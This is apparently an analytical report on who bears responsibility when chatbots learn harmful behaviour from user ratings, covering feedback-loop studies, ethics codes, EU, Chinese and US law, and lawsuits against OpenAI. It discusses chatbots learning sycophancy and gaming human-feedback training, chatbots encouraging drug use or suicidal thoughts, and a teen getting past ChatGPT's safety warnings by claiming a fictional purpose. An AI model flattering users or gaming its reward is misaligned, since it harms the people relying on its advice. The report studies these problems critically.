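The third link has the weakest support. People clearly like flattery, but they may have liked it just as much before they used a chatbot. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, and the increase was steeper if it flattered them. That suggests using a flattering chatbot can make people respond to it more warmly. But other reactions, such as their mood after a conversation, stayed flat or declined slightly.

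Pedreschi and colleagues explain that to observe the whole loop, researchers would need to know what the system offered people in each round, how they reacted and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Existing studies usually have only the reactions. None of the research described here followed the same users and the same deployed system through a complete cycle.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed real people's messages to GPT models and found that the variety of concepts in them dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased. We would expect such drops if models were learning people's beliefs and reinforcing them. But a new version can also attract different people or different tasks, and the messages do not show how OpenAI used earlier conversations in training.

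The same paper has a mathematical model of how a loop could trap a whole community in a false belief. One AI adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. The adviser gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 would mean trusting it as much as one's own. People treat the adviser as an independent source although it has learned partly from them, so they count their own opinions twice. The group becomes confident of a wrong answer if

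(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to create the trap. The model assumes that nobody allows for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users would work against the trap. People may also give an adviser less weight when it represents more people.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for models trained partly on text from earlier models. A fairly small share of high-quality real data can keep training stable. In the simplest case, each new training set is 10% fixed real data and 90% output from the previous model. Any departure from the real data then shrinks by a tenth each round, so less than 10% of it remains after 22 rounds.

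This remedy requires data that the model does not influence. Tests of whether a program runs correctly meet this requirement, and judgements from people who have never used the chatbot might too. Approval from its regular users would not if the chatbot were changing what they approve of.

A large provider could test whether a chatbot changes its users' preferences. It could give one random group of volunteers an agreeable chatbot and another a candid one for several months, then ask both groups to choose between the same pairs of answers. If the first group picked the agreeable answer 56% of the time and the second 55%, the chatbots would have shifted people's preferences by one percentage point. The provider would need about 40,000 people in each group, making one choice each, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also have to track who dropped out, because people who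 disliked their chatbot might be more likely to leave.

### What a rating says about a person's interests

A thumbs-up is decent evidence that a person liked a chatbot's answer. It is evidence that the answer was good for her only if she could tell whether it helped and her standard for judging it did not come from the chatbot.

The experiments on advice give good reason to doubt that people can always tell whether a system is good for them. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, suggest why people can like a system without benefiting from it. People learn how to treat others from reactions that vary with what they do. If a chatbot praises a clumsy apology as warmly as a good one, the user learns nothing about apologising, however pleasant the praise is. They worry most about adolescents, who are still learning such skills. The paper is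 an opinion piece without new data, but it fits the three-week study, in which people enjoyed being understood without getting the benefits that usually come with it.

Chatbots may change the standards people use to judge them. Suppose a company can offer either an agreeable chatbot or a candid one, and after a few months with either, 60% of users would prefer the one they had used. The company could not justify its choice by pointing to that majority, because the choice determined which chatbot most users would prefer.

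Counting only people's original preferences would not solve this, because someone who dislikes candid criticism at first may come to value it for good reasons, just as the participants who worked with an accurate program became better judges of the dots. It would be better to ask whether a person would approve of the change in herself if she understood how it came about. Regret is a sign that she would not, so companies could learn more by asking people about advice weeks later, when they have seen its results. Asking later would still miss people who continue to believe something false, so a company also has to check the system's answers or look at how people's beliefs and relationships develop over many conversations.

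This weakens the defence that a company that flatters its users is only giving them what they want, especially when it gives personal advice. The defence is stronger for coding assistants, whose work users can check more easily. The defence that users consented has a similar weakness, because someone who lets a company train on her ratings has not agreed to let its chatbot change her opinions.

Users also deserve less blame for honest ratings if months of flattery have taught them to mistake it for good advice. But the measured effects are too small to justify treating users as incapable of judging. In the experiment with faces, people kept their own answer in two-thirds of their disagreements with the network. Of the people who tried all three styles of chatbot, 45% chose one that did not flatter them.

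## What ethics codes and laws ask of each party

Governments and international organisations have assigned duties for AI in voluntary ethics codes and binding laws. The codes assign responsibility to a wider range of people, in some cases including ordinary chatbot users. The laws place almost every enforceable duty on companies. Few of these documents address people who train a system by using it.

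### Who counts as an actor

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in November 2021, has the widest definition. An "AI actor" is anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, including its use. The examples include end-users as well as programmers and companies, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe is an AI actor, even if she never rates an answer.

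UNESCO wants responsibility for AI-based decisions to fall on AI actors "corresponding to their role in the life cycle". This is milder than Floridi's scheme, in which everyone starts with full responsibility. But UNESCO does not explain what a user's role involves, and many of the duties it gives AI actors make sense only for organisations. For example, AI actors should make their algorithms explainable and tell users when a service relies on AI. A user can hardly do either, and the second duty treats users as separate from AI actors.

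The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, defines AI actors more narrowly. Under its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in May 2024), they are those who "play an active role" in a system's life, including people who deploy or operate it. Everyone else whom AI involves or affects is a stakeholder. The OECD lists users separately, among the people with whom AI actors should co-operate to manage risks, although one could argue that a chatbot user operates the chatbot. It also makes managing risks depend on an actor's role and "ability to act", which in a feedback loop points mainly to the provider.

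The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group in 2019, asks developers to build systems that meet a list of requirements, and deployers to make sure that the systems they use meet them. It says that end-users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to insist on them. The group's July 2020 checklist is also for developers and deployers. The experts knew that people can change a system by using it, and warned that malicious data may alter the behaviour of self-learning systems. They treated this as a data quality problem for developers to solve.

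A Chinese government committee published ethical norms for AI in September 2021 that apply to people and organisations who manage, develop, supply or use AI. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that use includes "purchasing, consumption, and operation". This covers ordinary consumers as clearly as UNESCO's definition does, but the committee also wrote five of its 18 specific norms for users.

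### Users' duties and users' rights in the codes

A full translation, AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), sets out what users should do:

- Weigh the benefits of an AI product and other people's interests before using it.
- Understand its limits and avoid misuse, including misuse that harms others unintentionally.
- Never use it for illegal activities or to endanger the public.
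- Report safety flaws and gaps in regulation promptly, and help to solve the problems.
- Learn the skills needed to operate and maintain it and to respond to emergencies.

Of the duties in the four codes, the duty to report comes closest to a duty about feedback. It would arguably have applied to someone who noticed that GPT-4o was urging people to act on impulse, but someone who simply enjoyed its compliments would have had nothing to report. The norm against unintended harm could in principle cover a careless thumbs-up, but users can take care over their ratings only if they know what the ratings do.

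These duties are also weak in practice because, as CSET points out, the norms include no means of enforcement and no punishments. On May 19, 2026, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published newer guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, but they do not obviously extend these duties. The introduction to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes the guidelines as a reference for businesses, regulators, testing institutions and industry associations, but does not list users.

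UNESCO and the OECD ask less of users. UNESCO wants all AI actors to make reasonable efforts to avoid reinforcing discrimination. Someone who systematically gave low ratings to answers that treated women and men equally would fail to meet that standard. The OECD asks all stakeholders to engage in "responsible stewardship", which commits an individual user to very little. In its 2024 revision, the OECD asked AI actors to guard against misuse, whether intentional or not, so the company must manage the risk of a group abusing its rating system.

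The codes are more specific about what others owe users. UNESCO says people should know when AI has informed a decision about them, and should be able to ask for the reasons and have a member of staff review it. They should normally be able to see and erase their personal data in AI systems. UNESCO also wants governments, companies and civil society to study how AI recommendations affect people's ability to decide for themselves, the less researched half of a feedback loop. The OECD wants anyone harmed by a system to get enough information to challenge its output.

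Under China's norms, suppliers should obtain users' consent, make it easy for them to stop using AI, plan for compensation and respond promptly to feedback. This pairs the user's duty to report a fault with the supplier's duty to deal with it, which is fairer than asking users for reports that the supplier can ignore.

Annotators get little attention. UNESCO encourages standards for annotating data so that people can tell how a dataset was made. These standards help people who use the data, but they don't improve annotators' pay or hours. The OECD does include labour rights among the things AI actors should respect.

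### The European Parliament's attempt to count training

In a resolution on robots, the European Parliament (2017) proposed that once the people ultimately responsible for a robot had been identified, their liability should depend on the instructions they had given it and on its autonomy. It added that, in general, "the longer a robot's training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer". The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

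The European Parliament's draft of May 2016 used "teacher" and "education" where the final version used "trainer" and "training". The draft also stated that the more a robot could learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". This was close to Matthias's view that learning weakens the maker's responsibility. In the final version, a greater ability to learn increased the trainer's responsibility but no longer reduced anyone else's.

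Both versions warned against confusing what a robot's trainer had taught it with what it had learned by itself. The two would be hard to separate in a chatbot that learns from ratings, because users reward flattery with their approval, but the chatbot finds the flattering answers by trying different ones.

The Parliament did not define "trainer". The resolution deals with cars, drones, and care and surgical robots, so its members may have been thinking of a person or company that trains one machine over a long period. Length of training is a poor measure of responsibility when many people do the training. If a million users each spend five seconds on a rating, they have trained the chatbot for almost 1,400 hours. An engineer might need one hour to double the weight of those ratings. By the Parliament's measure, the users would bear far more responsibility than the engineer, although she would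 have decided how much their ratings affected the chatbot. The level of instructions is a better measure, because the reward is in effect the instruction.

An annex to the resolution contains a model "licence for users". It would have allowed people to use robots without fear of physical or psychological harm and to expect a robot to do the tasks it was built for. In return, users would have had to respect other people's privacy, obey legal and ethical rules and not turn robots into weapons. The licence did not cover how users should train a robot, even though the Parliament wanted training to affect liability.

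The resolution was a request to the European Commission, which alone could propose the law. The National Law Review reported that the Commission responded on May 16, 2017, with a series of regulatory and policy initiatives. The sentence about trainers never became law. Neither did the Parliament's best-known idea, that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" who pay for the damage they cause. UNESCO later advised governments not to give AI systems legal personality.

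In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. Neither measured responsibility by length of training, but the AI Liability Directive could have affected some users. It would have let courts order providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. For a private user, the presumption would have applied only if the user had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions properly when required and able to do so. Rating a few answers would not have met that test, though an organised effort that corrupted a chatbot might have.

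The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive on October 6, 2025, because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that Poland had wanted to keep working on the proposal while it chaired the governments' negotiations. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

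### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers feedback loops in high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark students' work or judge whether someone can afford a loan. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that its biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must deal with any such loops that remain.

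The rule is meant for cases such as a recruitment tool that ranks applicants and learns from managers' hiring decisions. If the tool underrates applicants from one college and managers therefore never interview them, it never gets evidence that it was wrong. The provider could reduce the problem by giving some interviews to randomly chosen applicants, or by training the tool on later job performance instead of managers' choices. Performance records would still leave out applicants who weren't hired, so random interviews are probably the better remedy.

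Article 15 gives the managers no duties, although their decisions train the tool. It also requires providers to protect high-risk systems against tampering with their training data, so the provider must guard against an organised group feeding false decisions into the recruitment tool.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to check that it meets the legal requirements before releasing it. The provider must repeat the check after any change that affects compliance, unless the change comes from learning that the provider described in advance. Matthias thought that a manufacturer could disclaim what its machine learned later, but this rule requires the manufacturer to define the limits of that learning or repeat the check.

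A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the rule on feedback loops would not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery. The rule may not apply to every high-risk system trained on users' reactions either. A provider that collects feedback, trains a new version and tests it before release could argue that no version keeps learning after release, although the feedback loop is the same.

Other parts of the Act do apply to chatbots. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it includes a question about whether they used data from users' interactions. Readers can learn from the summary that a company trained on chats, but not how much weight it gave a thumbs-up. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

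The Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission extended this to techniques that a system learns without anyone intending it to, for example by gaming its training on human feedback. The chatbot that learned to encourage drug use when Williams and colleagues trained it comes close to this. Praising a bad business plan would seldom cause enough harm to fall under the ban.

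### Deployers, private users and the dates

The Act defines deployers to include individuals as well as organisations, but excludes personal, non-professional use. When an employee uses a recruitment tool at work, the deployer is her employer. A self-employed woman who asks a chatbot about her business plan is probably a deployer, but this makes little difference to her because most deployers' duties concern high-risk systems.

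Under European law, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and stop using the system if it appears dangerous. The law therefore requires organisations that are in a position to notice faults to give feedback about incidents and risks, but not about likes and dislikes.

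Someone who uses AI for purely private purposes has none of these duties, but she still has rights. A provider must make clear that she is dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. She can complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, and can ask for an explanation if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects her.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, similarly exempts purely personal activities. A user who pastes her sister's letter into a chat for private reasons normally doesn't violate it, but the company has duties to the sister once it processes the letter. If the company relies on its "legitimate interests" to train on such data, both the user and her sister can object, although the sister would first have to learn that the company is using her letter.

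Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

- **February 2, 2025:** the ban on harmful manipulation.
- **August 2, 2025:** duties for providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.
- **August 2, 2026:** the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- **December 2, 2027:** the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, including Article 15 and the deployers' duties. The original date was August 2026.
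- **August 2, 2028:** the same rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts, a year later than planned.

So the rule on feedback loops will bind nobody for another year.

### Products that learn after sale

The revised Product Liability Directive will matter sooner. The EU adopted it in October 2024, according to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, and it applies to products released after December 9, 2026. It covers software, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

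Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If someone were hurt, Matthias's lift manufacturer could not avoid paying by blaming what the lifts had learned.

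Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it released the product. The new directive removes this defence for faults in software that the manufacturer still controls, for instance because it can send updates. Chatbot providers generally keep such control. If an update or continued learning changes a product substantially, the changed version counts as a new release, so a chatbot released before the deadline could later come under the new rules.

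A small responsibility gap remains because the manufacturer may avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Countries can restrict this defence, and after the events of April 2025, a provider could hardly use it if the defect were flattery.

Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if other people helped cause the harm, so a provider cannot pay less because strangers corrupted its chatbot. The victim's own fault can reduce the payment, and a provider might argue that she was at fault because she had rewarded the bad advice before following it. Courts should be slow to accept this, since she probably relied on the chatbot because she could not judge the advice herself.

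The directive has two large limits for chatbots. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a broken friendship or savings lost on a bad business plan. It also does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper with a harmful health tip was not a defective product, and chatbot providers may argue the same about their advice. The courts have yet to decide, but the better view is that a chatbot is software that produces new answers for each person, and that its tendency to give dangerous ones is a fault in the software.

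### Chinese and American rules

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate users mainly through providers. If a user does something illegal with a chatbot, the provider must act, for example by issuing a warning or suspending the service, and must report it. To make the data accurate, providers must also give annotators clear instructions and training, which few other laws require. Chinese technical guidance from 2024 calls for a convenient way for users to stop a service from training on their input, and suggests a switch no more than four clicks from the main screen.

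The United States has no general federal law on AI systems that learn from their users, but it does have rules for medical devices. Once the Food and Drug Administration approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. As in the AI Act, the company has to decide in advance what its product may learn.

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that other people share the fault, so a Californian provider could try to reduce its share by blaming an organised group of raters. A European manufacturer could not do this in a product liability case. Another Californian law, in force since the same date, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for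 users who express suicidal thoughts. It lets injured people sue and puts no duties on users.

### The parties compared

The table describes EU law, except where it names a code or another kind of law.

| Party | Duties | Rights | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Avoid harmful manipulation; describe training data; control feedback loops in high-risk systems from December 2027 | Can set terms of use and exclude users who break them | For injury from a defective product, even without fault |
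| Deployer | Oversee and monitor high-risk systems and report incidents from December 2027 | Instructions and information from the provider | For its own fault under national law; as a manufacturer if it substantially changes a product and releases it |
| Annotator | Those in her contract | Local labour law; data protection | Rarely in person |
| Private user | None under the AI Act; avoid misuse and report flaws under China's norms | To know that she is dealing with AI, object to some uses of her data and claim for injury | For her own fault under national law |
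| Organised group | No specific duty about ratings | Its members have the same rights as other users | For intentional harm under national law |
| Affected non-user | None | Data protection; compensation for injury | None |

### A chatbot that its users made harmful

Suppose a provider releases a general chatbot in the EU in January 2027 and retrains it every month on users' ratings. A fitness company puts the chatbot on its website. Many people who want to lose weight quickly give high ratings to answers that support extreme diets, and an organised group does the same as a joke. Within a few months, the chatbot is encouraging anyone who mentions dieting to stop eating for days. A customer follows its advice and ends up in hospital.

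The customer has a good claim against the provider. If she can present a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the chatbot was defective if the provider refuses. The provider cannot defend itself by pointing out that users taught the chatbot to give this advice. It could argue that the advice was mere information, or that she was careless to follow it. The AI Act would add little, because its rule on feedback loops would not apply to a general chatbot, and its ban on manipulation would apply only if a regulator considered the encouragement manipulative or deceptive.

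If the fitness company instructed the chatbot to keep customers excited about losing weight, she could argue under national law that this was negligent. Her claim against the company is much weaker if it only put the chatbot on its website and had no sign of trouble.

The organised group could also be liable under national law. In Germany, for example, people who jointly commit a wrongful act are each liable for all the damage. But the customer would have to find the members, whose names the provider may have removed from the ratings before training, and show that they meant to cause harm or at least accepted the risk. The ordinary users who approved of the diets almost certainly broke no law. UNESCO would still count them as AI actors, with a responsibility that fits their role, but nobody could enforce it.

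Several people would get little or nothing, including a user whose marriage suffers because of the chatbot's advice but who has no medically recognised injury, and an annotator in Nairobi who saw disturbing conversations about eating disorders while rating answers for the same model. An EU directive that countries had to implement by December 2, 2026, makes it easier for people who work through online platforms to claim employee rights, but it covers only work done in the EU.

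The law also does little for users who gave the extreme diets a thumbs-down. They may have been the first to see the danger, but the provider does not have to tell them whether anyone acted on their warning. Although they can ask for a copy of their personal data, which may include their ratings, they have no right to learn how much those ratings affected the system.

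## Whether duties on users would prevent harm or move the blame

The law places few duties on private users, but companies impose more in their terms of service. ChatGPT users, for instance, agree not to use it for certain purposes. Such a rule can prevent harm if users follow it or the company enforces it. It can also give the company an excuse after harm has happened. A duty to give careful feedback could have either effect, and what companies have done with users' existing duties may help show which is more likely.

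### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August. They allege that the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, encouraged those thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family about them. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

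OpenAI replied in a court filing on November 25. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI also relied on its usage policies, which forbid people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

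The argument about causation could succeed regardless of the usage policies. The argument about misuse matters mainly if ChatGPT contributed to the death, because it would then shift some responsibility to the boy who died.

A rule against such use is a weak way to prevent harm. A teenager in that state is unlikely to read a usage policy, and one who obeyed it might stop telling the chatbot about his thoughts and still not tell anyone else. The rule is more useful as a reason for the company to act, for example by ending a conversation or alerting a parent.

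The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards worked some of the time. They also show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it hard to call Adam's use unforeseeable. OpenAI replies that he got past the warnings by pretending his questions had a harmless purpose, such as building a fictional character. Deception limits what a company can know, but a company can expect teenagers to try that excuse.

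No court seems to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' suit with 11 others. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), OpenAI supported this, the Raines opposed it, and all the cases had to pause until another judge took them over. The plaintiffs who asked to combine the cases allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence through features such as persistent memory and "heightened sycophancy". If they are right, OpenAI helped produce some of the behaviour it might call misuse.

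By late July there were about two dozen such suits, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there could soon be 50 or more. In the latest step on record, the new judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers on August 4 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The argument that one user broke the rules is probably weaker against a state that challenges a company's general conduct.

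In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Whether that is a good defense depends on what he typed. But if a company can be excused because it could not have known better, so can users who have no way to find out what their feedback does.

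### Duties about use, feedback and the system itself

The Raine case concerns a duty about use, meaning what people may do with a chatbot. OpenAI does not accuse Adam of teaching ChatGPT to harm anyone else. A duty about feedback would concern what people teach a system through their ratings and reactions. Someone can break either duty without breaking the other. For example, a person could ask for help with a fraud without rating any answers, or ask only for recipes but join a campaign to reward answers that promote dangerous diets.

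Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has also given users a duty towards the system itself by banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. As Business Standard reported in October, the ban applies only in extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the ban is a precaution.

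A user could break this rule in a private conversation that is never used for training. She could also corrupt a chatbot while being polite, by thanking it for bad advice. The exception for frustration matters because an angry complaint about a source the chatbot invented is useful feedback, and a ban that made people afraid to complain would make chatbots harder to correct.

Companies and critics may use "responsible use" to mean any of several duties. A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm does not cover how people rate its answers, so breaking the ban is no reason to blame a person for what the chatbot has learned.

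### What feedback tools tell people

People can give useful feedback only if a product lets them. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Google Search and Amazon's shopping assistant. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on those features. The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, lawyers and engineers, to score a selection of feedback tools against 11 criteria, such as how easy a tool was to find. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype while imagining that an AI feature had gone wrong, for example by giving a biased or inaccurate answer.

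Most existing tools did not explain what would happen to the feedback. Users could not tell whether it would train the model for everyone or only adjust their own recommendations, who would read it, or how much of the conversation the company would receive with it. When a product did explain this, it usually did so after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and sometimes after it had already sent the vote.

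Serious problems were often the hardest to report. The lists of ready-made complaints always covered quality, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Some of the eBay users who had to report something harmful did not use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because they thought these were only for voting. They mostly understood "unsafe" as physical danger, and many doubted that they could recognise a breach of privacy or copyright. A duty to report violations would therefore require judgements that people do not feel able to make. They could more easily describe what happened and let the company classify it.

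Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, six to eight plainly worded options, a text box and a separate way to report serious problems. They also recommend giving users a few seconds to withdraw a rating and a page that explains what the company does with feedback. Some of their advice is closer to marketing, such as stressing how users will benefit from giving feedback. A company should make that claim only if it is true, since a rating may help the company or other users much more than the person who gives it.

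eBay funded the research, employs two of the researchers and reviewed the manuscript, although researchers from outside the company ran the user tests. Thirteen people trying a prototype are enough to reveal confusing buttons. But nobody measured whether the new design produced better feedback or led a company to fix anything.

### What correcting a system does to the person who corrects it

Giving feedback can also change how people see a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 of the 90 photographs. One group corrected the errors by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed the program learned from this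 between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was right, and did not expect the program to change.

The researchers also varied when the errors appeared. Some people in each group saw the program's accuracy rise from 70% to 90%, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. Those who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than those who didn't, even when it seemed to be improving. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing errors makes them easier to remember.

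The people who made corrections also believed that the program was learning, so either the correcting or the belief could have caused the effect. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two in an experiment with 107 people, which reused some of the earlier data. Believing that the program was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed, but their trust and estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower. The researchers still write in their summary that correcting errors lowered trust, a stronger claim than these results support.

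Two more experiments, with 144 and 94 people, involved more subjective judgements. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the topic and rated the words, and some did this and also picked better words. Giving feedback did not significantly affect participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. But participants in all conditions came to think the program was getting more accurate, although it was not. The text program also gave more explanation than the face detector, so the difference in results may not be due to subjectivity.

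Judging a chatbot's advice is more like picking the important words than like finding faces. These experiments therefore give some reason to fear that people grow more satisfied with a chatbot that is not improving, whether or not they rate it. They would then notice fewer and fewer problems to report. Where errors are obvious, constant correction might instead make people distrust a system that works reasonably well, though a little distrust would be good for someone who relies on a flattering chatbot. The participants had to judge every item, as users might under a duty to check everything, and nothing in the results suggests that such a duty would make users better judges.

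### How much more reporting would help

A large provider may not need many more reports. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000 on a service with 100 million conversations a day. If 1% of the affected users report it, the provider receives 100 reports a day, which is enough if somebody reads them. If 10% reported it, the provider would receive 1,000 a day but learn little more.

On a specialised service with 10,000 conversations a day, the same fault appears about once a day. If 1% of the users who encounter it report it, the provider would wait an average of 100 days for a report, so one person who speaks up can help the provider learn of the fault much sooner.

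A duty to report is most reasonable when a user happens to notice a serious fault and has an easy way to describe it. She has no duty to look for faults. She has less reason to report one if the company never responds, and some users Frik and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone would read what they wrote.

### Power, knowledge and burden

These results suggest three tests for any proposed duty:

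- Power: the party can prevent or reduce the harm, alone or with others whom it can realistically organise.
- Knowledge: the party knows what its actions are likely to do, or could find out with reasonable effort.
- Burden: the duty costs the party no more than is fair, given the harm at stake, its resources and what it gains from the system.

The tests of power and knowledge resemble the usual conditions for blame, but here they concern what someone can do from now on. The test of burden is needed because people can sometimes prevent a harm only by making a sacrifice that nobody should ask of them, such as losing their only income. If a user doesn't know enough because the company has told her nothing, the company should inform her before anyone gives her a duty.

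A suicidal 16-year-old does badly on all three tests. He may have little control over his behaviour, he cannot know how a chatbot will respond after months of conversation, and it is unfair to make him responsible for managing a danger that adults with far more information could have reduced.

### Recording what feedback changed

In *FeedbackLogs*, Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) propose that developers record how feedback changes a system. The log starts by describing the data, the model and the measures of success. Each round of feedback gets an entry stating whom the developers asked and why, what those people said, which changes the developers considered, which they made and what effect each change had. The log ends by describing the revised system.

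In a hypothetical example that uses real measurements, a regulator requires an image recognition model to identify at least 50% of a set of difficult pictures of vehicles. The model identifies 34%. According to the log, no single change was enough, but a larger network and a different way of preparing the training pictures together raised the figure to 55%. An auditor could use the log to trace the steps from the requirement to the result.

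A similar log at OpenAI would have had entries for the thumbs-based reward and for the testers who thought HH felt off. Barker and colleagues stress that developers should also justify a decision not to act, so someone would have had to write down why the company released the model anyway. That record would have made the decision easier to question, though it might not have stopped the release.

A log's usefulness depends on how it measures success. A large streaming platform that tried the template recorded that it had added a "like" button and that people then clicked on more recommendations. The entry would have looked just as successful if those recommendations had been bad for viewers. Barker and colleagues also propose wide access to the logs within a company, but this helps outsiders only if the company shares the logs with an auditor or publishes a summary.

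This duty would bind the provider, which is able to keep a log and knows what to put in it. The burden seems fair. The three practitioners the researchers interviewed expected one person to be in charge of each log, and two thought chasing colleagues for information could be a nuisance. The template suits consultations with a few experts better than millions of clicks, but a provider could write one entry for each type of signal instead of each user.

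### Telling users what a rating does

A provider could state beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons whether a rating is used to train the model, how much of the conversation is sent with it and whether the user can withdraw it. A deployer that designs the feedback form would share this duty, and the provider would have to give the deployer the necessary information. This would take very little work compared with training a model.

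The benefit of a notice may also be small. The eBay users found a sample privacy notice clear, but some said they would probably not read it in real life, and it did not change how most of them felt about giving feedback. A notice is still worth having for those who want to know, but a company should not treat it as proof that every user understood. OpenAI's reliance on its usage policies risks treating the rules on self-harm this way. Telling people later what changed because of their reports would be more informative and would also give them a reason to send more.

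### Limiting the weight of short-term approval

Only the provider can decide how much a thumbs-up counts in training, so only the provider can have a duty to limit it. A fixed legal maximum would be crude, because a regulator could not choose a safe number without knowing the other rewards. In the earlier example, training began to favour flattery once user approval made up more than 40% of the reward, because candid answers scored 0.10 higher on the company's primary reward. If that advantage were only 0.05, the threshold would fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%.

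It would be better to require large providers to test several weights for user approval before a release and justify their choice to an auditor. Providers could also ask some users for their opinion again weeks later. They should not use a limit on approval as a reason to ignore complaints, because a user who reports that her flight booking does not exist is supplying a fact, not just expressing a taste as she would by enjoying a compliment.

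### Testing for harm to small groups

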